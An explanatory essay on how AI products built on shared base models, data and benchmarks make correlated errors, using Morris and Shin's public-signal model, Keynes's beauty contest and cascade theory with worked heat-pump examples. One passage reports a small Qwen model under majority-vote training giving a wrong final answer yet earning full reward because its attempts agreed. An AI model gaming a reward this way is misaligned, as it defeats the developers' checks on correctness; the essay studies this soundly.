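# Shared signals and correlated errors across AI systems built on common foundations

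## How many AI systems can be wrong together

Many AI products that look separate to their users are built on the same few large models. Their developers also use overlapping collections of text and tune their products to the same tests. A mistake in any of these shared foundations, whether models, data or tests, can appear in every system that depends on it, on the same case and at the same time, so agreement among such systems is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Economists have studied a similar problem among investors and forecasters, who all see the same public news, hold some evidence of their own, and often gain by matching one another. The economists' models offer a way to work out when what AI systems share makes them more accurate as a group and when it makes them less accurate.

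### From one base model to many products

Developers build a large AI model in stages. In the first, called pre-training, they feed it enormous quantities of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever its output is wrong. The result is a base model, which has general knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

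Few firms can pay that, and most don't need to. A firm can take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of material chosen for a task. A hospital supplier, for instance, might use a large set of radiological images. The firm then adds an interface, filters and access to its own records, and sells the result under its own name. It can also rent access to another company's system without fine-tuning it, as many firms do for customer service chatbots. Developers test their systems on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of scored tasks. Competitors who want high scores on the same benchmarks have a reason to develop their products in similar ways, even when they started from different base models.

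In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) named models of this kind "foundation models." They noted that an improvement to the base model can benefit every system built on it, but a defect can also spread to all those systems.

A single base model can have many descendants. Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models for others to use and modify, reports more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 1.86 million of them and traced which models descend from which. It shows one IBM base model with 146 derivatives and finds that models of the same family resemble each other significantly. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is far bigger. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives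 of Qwen, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Neither figure measures how many people rely on Qwen, since Hugging Face has no data on private deployments. Fortune (2026) points out that this kind of growth is self-reinforcing, because more developers make more derivatives, which bring in more users.

A customer may not know which model family a product is built on. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor released a model called Composer 2, and users noticed references in it to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud to see Kimi "provide the foundation". Before that, a programmer who checked Composer 2's answer against Kimi's would have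 counted them as two independent opinions, when they were perhaps only partly independent. Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Measurements would be needed to show how much of a base model's error remains after that much further training.

### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

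Suppose 25 AI products each estimate a house's sale price. Each is typically off by $20,000, too high as often as too low. If their errors are independent, the high estimates largely offset the low ones, and the average of the 25 estimates is typically off by $20,000 divided by the square root of 25, or $4,000.

Now suppose that all 25 products run on one base model, and that half of each product's error variance (the average of its squared errors) comes from that model. The base model pushes all the estimates for a given house in the same direction, up for some houses and down for others. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, each product has an error variance of 400, of which 200 is shared and 200 is its own. Averaging the estimates divides the products' own part by 25, leaving 8, but doesn't reduce the shared part. The average therefore has an error variance of 208 and a typical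 error of about $14,400. Adding more products can't bring the typical error below about $14,100.

Each product is exactly as accurate in the second case as in the first, so a buyer who tests them one at a time will find no difference. Individual error and group error therefore need to be measured separately. Individual error, the average of the members' squared errors, is 400 in both cases. Group error, the squared error of the group's average answer, rises from 16 to 208. The increase comes from the error correlation, written ρ, which measures how far two systems err on the same cases and in the same way. It is zero in the first case and one half in the second. The loss can also be expressed as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated panel. Dividing 400 by 208 gives 1.9, so the 25 products together carry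 slightly less information than two independent ones.

### Keynes's contest and the choice to lean on what everyone sees

The products discussed so far share an error because they share a part. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes described people who converge for another reason. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick. But the others are doing the same, so she has to guess what they, on average, expect the average opinion to be. Keynes believed that some players take this reasoning several steps further.

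He was explaining how expert investors can fail to correct a mistaken market. He observed that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will price it at 20 in three months. An investor in that position has good private evidence and a sound reason not to act on it. In the contest, then, agents do more than average their evidence. They may also choose to give shared information more weight than its accuracy justifies, because they know everyone else sees it.

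The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin turned the contest into a model that can be solved exactly in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). The model's terms are useful well outside finance.

A public signal is information about the truth that every agent receives with the same error, such as a published price index that all 25 products consult. A private signal is information that only one agent has, with its own error, such as a survey of the house that only one firm has paid for. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so halving the typical error quadruples the precision. Morris and Shin write α for the precision of the public signal and β for that of the private one. The coordination motive, r, is the share of an agent's reward that depends on being close to what the others do rather than to the truth. When r is zero, the reward depends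 only on accuracy, and as r approaches one, it depends almost entirely on matching the others.

An agent with no reason to coordinate weights its two signals by their precision, so equally precise signals get half the weight each. If the agent also has a reason to match the others, the public signal becomes more useful, because it is evidence about what the others will say as well as about the house. The private signal is much less useful for predicting the others. Each agent therefore gives more weight to the public signal, and any error in that signal moves the whole group in the same direction. Morris and Shin stress that the group overreacts to the public signal even though every agent responds sensibly to its own rewards.

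### Three routes to the same mistake

Discussions of AI systems that fail together often conflate three mechanisms, partly because economists use the word "herding" in several senses. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could promote herding in financial markets, since firms would tend to decide alike if all of them were "getting the same signal from a base model". *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) quotes this warning, which describes firms relying on a common source rather than copying, or trying to copy, one another.

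**Inherited error** is the mechanism in the house-price arithmetic. If the base model learned from outdated prices for some district, all 25 products will undervalue houses there. This would happen even if each product ran alone on a separate computer with no information about the others, and rewarding them strictly for accuracy would not by itself remove the error.

Chosen weight, the mechanism in Keynes's contest, requires agents that gain by matching each other. Suppose customers drop any product whose quotes stand out from its rivals' quotes. Each product then does better by staying near the published index, even when its own surveyor's notes suggest a different quote. If the reward for matching disappears, the extra weight on the index should disappear too. The products will still give the index the weight that its accuracy justifies, so its errors will still affect their quotes.

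An experiment can tell the two apart. Ballestero and colleagues asked large language models, which are AI models that produce text, to name something such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. Some models only had to give a valid answer, others were rewarded for giving the same answer as another player, and others for giving a different one. Agreement in the first group reflects similarity the models already have, called primary monoculture. Any change in the other groups reflects an adjustment to incentives, called strategic monoculture. The researchers found both. Even with nothing at stake, the models agreed with copies of themselves more often than people agreed with one another, and they agreed more when rewarded for matching and less when rewarded for differing. Any city would have been a correct answer, so the experiment measures shared choices and provides only indirect evidence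 about shared mistakes.

The last mechanism is the information cascade, in which agents act one after another and copy earlier agents. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain it with a queue of people who must each adopt or reject something. Each person has a private signal that is more likely right than wrong, and can see the choices of those ahead but not their signals. Ann goes first and follows her signal. Suppose she adopts. Bob adopts too if his signal agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. If Carol sees two adoptions, they outweigh her own signal, whatever it is, so she adopts. Because her choice reveals nothing about her signal, the next person is in the same position and also adopts, as does everyone after that.

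The queue loses a lot of evidence this way. If each signal is right 70 percent of the time, the rules of the example imply that the queue settles on the correct choice only about 75 percent of the time, whether ten people follow or ten thousand. If people had shown one another their signals instead of their choices, a long queue would have come arbitrarily close to certainty. Cascades are also easy to break, because the whole queue is relying on the evidence of two or three people, and a modest amount of new information can reverse its choice.

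A cascade therefore requires agents to act in sequence and to see what others did. Inherited error requires neither, and in Morris and Shin's model everyone acts at once. Morris and Shin note that a cascade and an overweighted public signal both waste valuable private information, but by "very different" mechanisms. Cascades also don't require a reward for matching others, since Carol is paid only for being right. In practice the mechanisms will mix. Products built on one base model might inherit an error, publish their estimates, and then treat each other's estimates as fresh evidence. The remedies are still not interchangeable, because hiding the products' estimates from one another could stop a cascade but would not remove an inherited error.

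The economists' terms are hard to apply to AI for another reason. In Morris and Shin's model, every agent knows which of its two signals is public. But an AI product's answer blends the base model's contribution with the firm's own, and perhaps nobody, including the firm, can tell which part is shared.

### Two questions about any group of systems

A good base model, which few firms could have built for themselves, can make every product in a group more accurate and still make the group's average less accurate. In the house-price case, 25 fully independent products could each be off by about $72,000, more than three times as much as each of the 25 products on one base model, and their average would be just as accurate. Someone who can consult all 25 should prefer the independent group as long as its members are off by less than that, but a person who consults only one product should take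 one with the shared base.

The other question is how fragile the result is. Critics of shared models use the farming term "monoculture" for cases where many decision makers use the same model, or models that behave alike. A field planted with a single crop may yield well for years and then be wiped out by one pest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against settling the question by that analogy. After considering the main objections, they judge monoculture less harmful than its critics suppose. They are more persuaded, though, by the argument that independent judges can together bring in more information than a single judge can.

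The analogy is accurate in that average performance can conceal a bad day. A common shock is a fault or false input that reaches all the systems at once through something they share. If someone corrupts the price index, or an update damages the base model, all 25 estimates can move together by far more than the usual $20,000, and an accuracy record from ordinary conditions would not show how far they could move.

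## Describing what the systems share and what they are rewarded for

Suppose 100 firms sell heat pumps in the same country, and each uses an AI assistant to estimate how many units the whole market will buy next year. The true number, which nobody knows yet, is θ. All the assistants run on one base model, which gives every firm the same forecast, y = θ + η, where η is the error. Each firm i also has an estimate based on its own orders and enquiries, x_i = θ + ε_i, where the error ε_i is unrelated to any other firm's error. In Morris and Shin's terms, y is the public signal and x_i is firm i's private signal.

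Suppose also that each signal is typically off by 10,000 units. In thousands of units, each signal's error variance is 100, so the precisions α and β are both 0.01.

To describe a real group this way, an analyst has to find out which errors the systems share and what each firm or system gains by agreeing with the others. Both tasks are harder than the example suggests.

### Shared errors in private records

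Firms are more likely to give thousands of order records to the assistant than to read them by hand, and the base model may misread every firm's records in the same way, perhaps by counting cancelled orders as sales. Each firm's private signal then becomes x_i = θ + ξ + ε_i, where ξ is an error that all the firms' signals share. Morris and Shin suggest this form as more realistic, and report that correlated errors have qualitatively similar effects in a two-player version of their model.

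Firms can't find ξ by comparing their figures, because subtracting one firm's figure from another's cancels both θ and ξ and leaves only the difference between ε_i and ε_j. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, demonstrated this with 15,600 annual reports filed by US companies. Four language models from three model families searched the same selected passages for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun then revised one rule for all four models, to also count the limits they had found in loan documents attached to the reports. The share of reports flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

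About one in twenty of the reports in which all four models found no limit did contain one. Gun traced all 16 misses in the sample to rules the models shared, such as which passages the software selected for reading. Other language models did the checking, so the count excludes any limits they also missed. The misses came from the surrounding software and instructions, so ξ can appear even in a group with several base models.

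### Degrees of publicity

With ξ in the records, signals no longer divide cleanly into public and private. *On the Sources and Value of Information* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008) places them on a scale instead. In its model, a sender, such as a central bank, observes the truth with some error and announces what it observed. Each listener then adds its own error in hearing or interpreting the announcement. The correlation ρ between the errors in any two listeners' versions of the signal equals the sender's share of the total error variance. It is one for a fully public signal and zero for a fully private one.

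Both of the heat-pump signals probably fall in between. Different prompts, fine-tuning and random variation will give each firm a slightly different version of the base model's forecast. If the forecast has an error variance of 100, of which 80 is common to all firms, its ρ is 0.8. If ξ and ε_i each contribute 50 to the records' error variance, the ρ of the records is 0.5.

Myatt and Wallace define a signal's publicity as 1/(1 − rρ), where r is the coordination motive, and find that a signal's influence is proportional to its precision times its publicity. When r is 0.5, the forecast has a publicity of 1.67 and the records 1.33. When r is zero, every signal has a publicity of 1, so influence is proportional to precision alone.

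The formula assumes that the errors in different signals are unrelated. That is doubtful when one base model both makes the forecast and reads the records, since it may be too optimistic in both. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) points out that an agent can correct for related errors by adjusting its weights. But the agent would have to know how the errors are related, and a firm usually has no way to find out.

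An analyst also has to decide what to count as shared, and availability is a poor guide. Hellwig and colleagues observe that information anyone could look up is "effectively private" if the others haven't looked, so a trade report that only one assistant retrieves counts as a private signal. But agents that want to match one another will tend to look in the same places. In the model from *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* (2009), they pay attention only to the clearest sources, even inaccurate ones, and the information they gather becomes more public as their motive to coordinate grows stronger.

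Using different base models doesn't guarantee independent forecasts either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This measure can overstate how much the models have in common, since two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have a correlation of 1. Even so, the result gives a business little reason to treat a second AI company's model as an independent opinion.

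Sharing a method may contribute less to shared errors than sharing information, at least among people. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares human forecasters in a large tournament. Those with the same training were wrong together no more often than those with different training. Teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams, although the teams may not have formed at random. This comparison is hard to apply to AI because pre-training gives a base model most of its information as well as its methods.

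### Sharing an error without knowing it

The theory fits AI systems worst in what it assumes each agent knows. Morris and Shin call a signal public only if it is common knowledge, meaning that every agent sees it, knows that the others see it, knows that they know this, and so on. But as the Composer 2 case showed, a firm may not know what its own assistant runs on, let alone what its rivals' assistants run on, and the assistant's input may not include this information.

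The effect of common noise doesn't depend on this knowledge. The shared error survives averaging, as in the house-price example. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* makes the same point about human judges. A simple average of their estimates gives too much weight to the information they share and too little to what each knows privately, even if none of them wants to agree with the others. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) warns of a related mistake by observers. It treats an AI credibility label on a news story as a public signal whose influence on many readers "can be mistaken for independent crowd agreement."

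The extra weight that agents give to a public signal depends on their knowing that others have it too. Suppose a firm's base model forecasts 100,000 units and its own records suggest 120,000. The two signals are equally precise, so its best estimate is 110,000. If it also wants to match the other firms, it has to predict their average estimate. It knows they all have the 100,000 forecast, and it expects their records to average 110,000, its best estimate of the truth, so it predicts that their estimates will average 105,000. By the same reasoning, it expects the others to predict 102,500 on average, and each further step halves the remaining distance to the public forecast. The firm therefore gains by giving a forecast below 110,000.

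Now suppose the firm believes the forecast is private, like its records. It expects the errors in the other firms' forecasts to average out too, so it predicts an average estimate of 110,000, the same as its own. Further steps of reasoning don't change the figure. Morris and Shin show that the extra weight disappears when expectations about others reduce to the firm's own estimate in this way. Firms unaware of what they share would therefore give the forecast only the weight its precision justifies.

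A high error correlation is therefore not enough to predict that agents will rely too heavily on a shared source. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, show that a prediction based on correlation can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In their example, two depositors each receive good, middling or bad news about a bank, and one with middling news withdraws her money only if she thinks the other is likely enough to withdraw. The economists make the news more correlated partly by replacing cases in which one depositor hears good news and the other bad with cases in which one hears good news and the other middling. A depositor with middling news then has more reason to think the other has good news and will stay, so a run that was possible before may become impossible. Their depositors choose between two actions, while the heat-pump firms choose a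 number, so the example doesn't predict what the firms would do. But it shows that an analyst needs to ask what each agent can infer about the others from its own information.

### Where a reason to match could come from

The coordination motive, r, can be hard to infer from a contract. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) offers a practical definition: how far an agent's best action moves when the average action of the others rises by one unit and nothing else changes. If the agent's best action rises by 0.3, r is 0.3; r is zero if the action stays the same and negative if it falls.

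**Grading by other models** creates a positive motive to match other systems when the grader's answers stand in for the truth. If a vendor bases half of an assistant's score on actual sales and half on closeness to other assistants' forecasts, r is 0.5. A single grading model has much the same effect if its errors resemble the group's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges overstate the accuracy of less accurate models because errors are correlated across models. Tuning a product to such scores partly trains it to repeat the judge's mistakes.

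When developers have no answer key, they can train a model on its own outputs by having it attempt each problem several times and rewarding the attempts that match the majority. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on science questions in this way. In two examples from late in training, the model reached the correct result in its working but gave 0 as its final answer, and it earned the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed. Here r is effectively one, because the reward depends on whether an attempt matches the majority, not on whether it is correct. The model did not need to know what it shared with anything else, because the training algorithm strengthened whatever earned the reward. Training can therefore produce a pull towards common answers even without the reasoning about other agents in Morris and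 Shin's model.

Developers can also take the votes from other models. *Co-RL* (2026) finds that a model trained on its own majority vote reinforces whichever answer it already favours, while under peer voting the direction of learning depends on the peer's accuracy. Peers that share the model's error would offer little protection. Voting can sometimes replace checking against correct answers, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) seeks to explain when by examining whether errors in the reward have a shared component across a batch of training problems. A heat-pump firm with no reason to match its rivals may still use an assistant whose training rewarded matching.

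Anyone who plans to resell at a market price has a motive to match other traders, as Keynes's investors did. A firm that buys copper for its own use mainly needs to know its own requirements. Trading on a common price doesn't prove that traders have a motive to match one another. In the model in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026), investors aren't rewarded for matching one another, yet they respond less to private clues once better AI lets them extract more from public records.

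Common standards can have a similar effect to resale, because a refrigerant or a control system is worth more to a firm if its rivals choose the same one. Angeletos and Pavan analyse a model in which the return on investment rises with total investment, and note that economists use variants of it to study network effects and technology adoption.

The motive is zero for a research company that is paid only for accuracy. It is negative if the heat-pump firms use their forecasts to decide how much to produce, because a firm that expects its rivals to produce a lot also expects a lower price, and should produce less. If they use the same forecasts to set prices, the motive is positive again, since a firm can charge more when its rivals do. Sharing a source can also lead firms to hire fewer high-productivity applicants. In a numerical example from Ballestero and colleagues, these applicants make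 up 73 percent of each of two firms' workers when the firms' AI agents study different sources, and 69 percent when they study the same one.

### Choosing which error to count

A base model can look better or worse depending on whether the analyst counts individual error or group error. Myatt and Wallace compare several such measures. Individual error equals group error plus the spread of the firms' estimates around their average. The table applies this identity to the 100 heat-pump firms, with errors in thousands of units, squared. A firm that uses both signals weights them equally. For simplicity, every firm receives the same forecast, and where the base model reads the records, ξ accounts for half of their error variance.

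| What the firms use | Individual error | Group error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own records, read without the base model | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Those records and the base model's forecast | 50 | 25.25 | 24.75 |
| Own records, read by the base model | 100 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Those records and the base model's forecast | 50 | 37.6 | 12.4 |

In the top two rows, adding the forecast reduces a firm's typical error from 10,000 units to about 7,100, but raises the typical error of the average from 1,000 units to about 5,000. Which matters more depends on how people use the estimates. If each firm fills its own warehouse and can't pass surplus stock to a rival, its loss depends on its own error. If an electricity company plans the grid from the average of the 100 estimates, the error of the average matters more. Morris and Shin calculate that someone who cared only about the average would want each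 agent to give the public signal a weight of α/(α + nβ), where n is the number of agents. For the 100 firms, that is about 1 percent, compared with the 50 percent that is best for each firm alone.

The bottom two rows reverse the result again. When the base model reads the records, its readings introduce a separate shared error, and adding the forecast lowers group error from 50.5 to 37.6. An official who told the firms to ignore the forecast and use only their own records would now make the average less accurate. This result assumes that the base model's reading errors are unrelated to its forecasting errors. If both errors are usually in the same direction, the gain from adding the forecast shrinks and can disappear.

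Spread can also be harmful in itself. Angeletos and Pavan use this to explain why economists whose models predict the same behaviour reached opposite conclusions about public information. In Morris and Shin's model, agreement has no value to society, so a more precise public signal can do harm. In some models of the wider economy, differences between firms' prices are wasteful, so a public signal that reduces them does good.

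Even a single group answer can become better for some users and worse for others. In one of Shimao's simulated markets, the spread of advanced AI reduced what the market price added to an advanced analysis of public records by about 13 percent, but increased what an observer with limited computing power could learn from the same price by about 36 percent.

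## Calculating the weight of the shared signal and when it does harm

Firms that share a forecast and gain by matching one another give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin's model can be used to calculate that extra weight and to find when the firms would be better off without the forecast. The effect is easiest to see if each heat-pump firm's own records are much more accurate than the base model's forecast. Suppose the forecast is still typically off by 10,000 units, but the records are off by about 3,500, with errors unrelated to one another or to the forecast's. With errors measured in tens of thousands of units, the forecast's precision α is 1 and the records' precision β is about 8. Three quarters of each firm's reward depends on matching the others, so r is 0.75.

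### From the reward to the weight

If firm i submits the estimate a_i, Morris and Shin give it a reward of

−(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

The first term penalises distance from the truth. In the second term, L_i is the average squared distance between firm i's estimate and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i across all firms. A firm gains when its estimate is closer than average to the others', but subtracting L̄ makes this contest zero-sum, so the firms' total reward depends only on accuracy.

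In a large group, one firm can't noticeably change L̄. It therefore minimises the rest of its penalty, and setting the derivative to zero gives its best reply:

a_i = (1 − r)E_i(θ) + rE_i(ā)

Here E_i is the firm's expectation given what it knows, and ā is the average of all estimates. When r is 0.75, the firm submits a quarter of its own best estimate plus three quarters of what it expects the others to submit on average.

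Its best estimate weights the signals by precision: E_i(θ) = (αy + βx_i)/(α + β), or one ninth of the forecast plus eight ninths of its records. To predict ā, suppose that every other firm gives its own records a weight of k and the forecast 1 − k. The errors in the records average out, so ā = kθ + (1 − k)y, and firm i expects it to be kE_i(θ) + (1 − k)y. Putting this into the best reply gives firm i's records a weight of (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β). All the firms are in the same position, so this weight must itself equal k. Solving for k gives β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), which leaves the public signal with a weight of

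α/(α + β(1 − r))

The firms behave as if their records had a precision of 2 instead of 8. They give the forecast a weight of 1/3, although accuracy alone would justify only 1/9. If the forecast is 100,000 units and a firm's records point to 109,000, the firm's best estimate is 108,000, but it submits 106,000.

Following the firm's beliefs about the others' beliefs gives the same answer. As when the two signals were equally precise, these beliefs move closer to the forecast at each step. The firm's own best estimate is 108,000, it expects the others' estimates to average about 107,100, and it expects the others to predict an average of about 106,300. Each step multiplies the distance to the forecast by β/(α + β), here 8/9 instead of one half, because every firm gives some weight to the forecast, which it knows the others also have. The best reply gives these successive beliefs weights of 0.25,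 0.19, 0.14 and so on, each three quarters of the one before, and the weighted sum is again 106,000. Morris and Shin note that this movement towards public information doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve.

Real firms want to match some firms more than others. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) gives each pair of agents its own coordination motive and finds that an agent's response to the public signal rises with its own motives and with those of the agents it wants to match. A firm that cares only about staying near the market leader will therefore rely more on the forecast if the leader strongly wants to match another firm.

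### When a better forecast makes each firm worse

Each estimate contains one third of the forecast's error and two thirds of the error in the firm's own records. Squaring these shares and multiplying by the error variances gives an individual error of 1/9 + 1/18, or 0.167. The general formula is

[α + β(1 − r)²]/[α + β(1 − r)]²

Without the forecast, each firm would use only its records and have an individual error of 0.125. If the firms had the forecast and cared only about accuracy, the error would be 0.111. In units sold, the typical error is about 4,100 with the forecast and the matching reward, 3,500 without the forecast, and 3,300 with accuracy-only weights. Under the matching reward, the forecast makes every firm less accurate, yet no firm can gain by changing only its own weights.

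A more precise forecast contains less error, but the firms also give it more weight and their own records less. Morris and Shin show that this second effect is larger when α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, so extra public precision then raises individual error. This can happen only if r is more than one half. In the example, α equals the threshold of 1, the precision at which individual error is highest. The table shows what happens on either side of the threshold, with β at 8, r at 0.75 and a very large group of firms.

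| Precision of the forecast (α) | Weight on the forecast | Individual error | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.148 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.085 | 0.080 |

Individual error starts to fall once α passes 1, but the firms do better than they would with no forecast only when α exceeds (2r − 1)β, which is 4. Between those two values, either improving the forecast or abolishing it would help. Morris and Shin conclude that someone who could choose the public signal's precision, up to some limit, should choose either the limit or no public signal. By contrast, more precise private signals always reduce individual error in their model.

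### What happens to the average

In a very large group the errors in the firms' own records cancel, and the average estimate contains only the forecast's error, multiplied by the weight the firms give it. Group error is therefore

α/(α + β(1 − r))²

Group error in the example is 0.111, compared with 0.012 without the matching reward (r = 0). The reward triples the weight on the forecast, which multiplies group error by nine.

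The matching reward also raises the correlation between two firms' errors. This correlation is group error divided by individual error, which is 1/9 when r is zero and 2/3 when r is 0.75. The effective number of votes falls from 9 to 1.5, although the firms have the same information in both cases. A high measured correlation between AI systems could therefore come from what they share, from a reward for agreeing, or from both.

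Even without the matching reward, firms put too much weight on the forecast for anyone who uses their average. A firm that cares only about its own accuracy counts error in the forecast and error in its records equally, but averaging removes most of the records' error and none of the forecast's. The best weight on the forecast for the average of n firms is α/(α + nβ), which is 1/9 for a single firm and 1/801 for 100 firms. The average of 100 accuracy-seeking firms would typically be off by about 1,150 units, compared with about 350 if they ignored the forecast.

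With the matching reward, the forecast would improve the average of the 100 firms only if its precision exceeded 796, which would make it about as accurate as all their records pooled. This threshold applies only if the records' errors are unrelated, and they may be related if the base model also reads the records.

### Svensson's objection

The economist Lars Svensson accepted Morris and Shin's algebra but concluded that it favours transparency, whereas many readers had taken their result as a warning to central banks against publishing too much. In *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, Svensson (2006) points out that (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than 1/8, its value when r is 3/4. So a small improvement in the public signal can do harm only if that signal is less than one eighth as precise as a single agent's private one. If r is 5/8 or 7/8, it must be less than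 one tenth as precise. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private firm does, and cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were better than private ones.

He also compared having the public signal with not having it. Since (2r − 1)β is always less than β, a public signal at least as precise as the private one is always better than none. The comparison is hypothetical, though, because some public information always exists.

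The heat-pump example is thus an extreme case, with r at 3/4 and a precision ratio of exactly 1/8. But because precision depends on squared errors, a forecast one eighth as precise as a firm's records has a typical error only about 2.8 times as large. A base model trained before a change in subsidies could easily be that much worse than a firm's current order book. But on questions where a firm has little evidence of its own, Svensson's objection is probably right, and a better shared model will make each firm more accurate.

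The objection is much weaker for group error, which Svensson did not consider. In the table, group error rises until α reaches β(1 − r), or 2, so the harmful range for small improvements is twice as wide. In the bottom row, the equal-precision case that he regarded as conservative, the forecast reduces each firm's typical error from about 3,500 units to 2,900 but raises the typical error of the 100-firm average from about 350 to 2,800.

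In their *Reply*, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions about the original model. They added that the precision a public signal needs to be better than none is high when r is close to 1. This threshold is (2r − 1)β, where β is the private signal's precision, so at r = 0.95 it is 90 percent of β. Whether a particular signal reaches the threshold is an empirical question.

They also pointed out that the original model assumes unrelated errors, which is wrong if a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold. In their example, two agents' private signals share an error z, and r is only 0.5. A central bank has two sources, one with z and one without it. The bank can publish its best estimate from both or use only the clean source, the one without z. When the two sources are equally precise, combining them doubles the precision of what the bank publishes. Yet by their formula,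 the individual error is 0.389 with the combined estimate and 0.347 with the clean source alone. The more precise signal does harm even though it is as precise as the private signals and r is too low for harm in the original model.

Svensson replied in a footnote that the bank's tainted source would reasonably contain only half as much of z, which is what would happen if the bank simply averaged the private signals. Individual error then falls to 0.2, and publishing the combined estimate helps. So correlation doesn't always reverse his conclusion, but it makes precision alone a poor guide to whether publishing helps. A base model that both makes the forecast and reads the records could create the same problem.

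### When matching is worth something to everyone

Morris and Shin's firms gain nothing as a group from matching. In other settings agreement has real value, and the extra weight on the shared signal may then be justified or even too small. Angeletos and Pavan deal with this by comparing two numbers. One is r, the coordination that agents want. The other, written here as r*, is the coordination that would be best for the group if each member still had only its own information. It depends on how costly two kinds of error are:

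r* = 1 − (cost of error in the average)/(cost of spread around the average)

If r > r*, the agents give the public signal too much weight. If r* ≥ r ≥ 0, a more precise public signal always helps, provided the agents would make the right choices if they knew the truth.

In Morris and Shin's model, both kinds of error do equal harm, so r* is zero and any positive r is excessive. For someone who uses only the average of 100 firms, spread among the firms does almost no harm and r* is −99, which is why an r of zero was still too high for the average.

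Angeletos and Pavan's investment model gives the opposite result. Each firm's return rises with total investment, perhaps because a larger industry trains more installers, and r* is twice r. The firms match one another too little because each ignores the benefit its investment brings to the others. A better public forecast therefore helps them, even if it makes total investment more volatile. In some models of firms that set prices, r* is also above r, because differences in prices are wasteful. If firms compete by choosing quantities, r and r* are both negative and r* is again twice r. The firms would then earn higher profits if they all relied even more on private information than they do.

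Angeletos and Pavan also separate the accuracy of information from its commonality, which is the correlation between the errors in agents' best estimates. A better public signal raises both. If agents would choose correctly when they knew the truth, only the rise in commonality can do harm. If they would still choose wrongly, for instance because a market distortion makes private returns differ from social ones, even accurate private information can leave everyone worse off. For a group of AI systems, r* has to come from the people who use the answers, and two users of the same group can have different values of r*.

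### How shared information reduces private effort

So far the firms' records have had a fixed precision. In practice firms pay for records, surveys and staff, and a free forecast gives them a reason to spend less. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, builds on earlier work by Luca Colombo and Gianluca Femminis, in which each agent chooses and pays for the precision of its private signal before playing Morris and Shin's game. If each unit of precision costs c, agents choose

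β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

Each unit of public precision therefore displaces 1/(1 − r) units of private precision, or four when r is 0.75. If a unit of private precision costs 1/144, firms with no forecast buy 12 units. A forecast with a precision of 1 reduces this to 8, as in the example, and one with a precision of 3 reduces it to zero. Individual error rises with the forecast's precision, from 0.083 to 0.167 to 0.333, until the firms stop collecting information.

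Even so, the firms are better off once their savings on research are counted. Colombo and Femminis showed that these savings always outweigh the lost accuracy when each unit of precision costs the same. In the example, a firm's combined loss from inaccuracy and research spending falls from 0.104 with no forecast to 0.083 with a forecast precision of 3. People who rely on the estimates but don't pay for the research get less accurate estimates and none of the savings.

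Ui finds that this reassuring result holds for every value of r only if the cost per unit of precision is constant. If each extra unit costs more than the last, firms cut back less, save less, and can end up worse off overall. When the cost rises with the square of precision, firms can end up worse off only if r is above 0.75.

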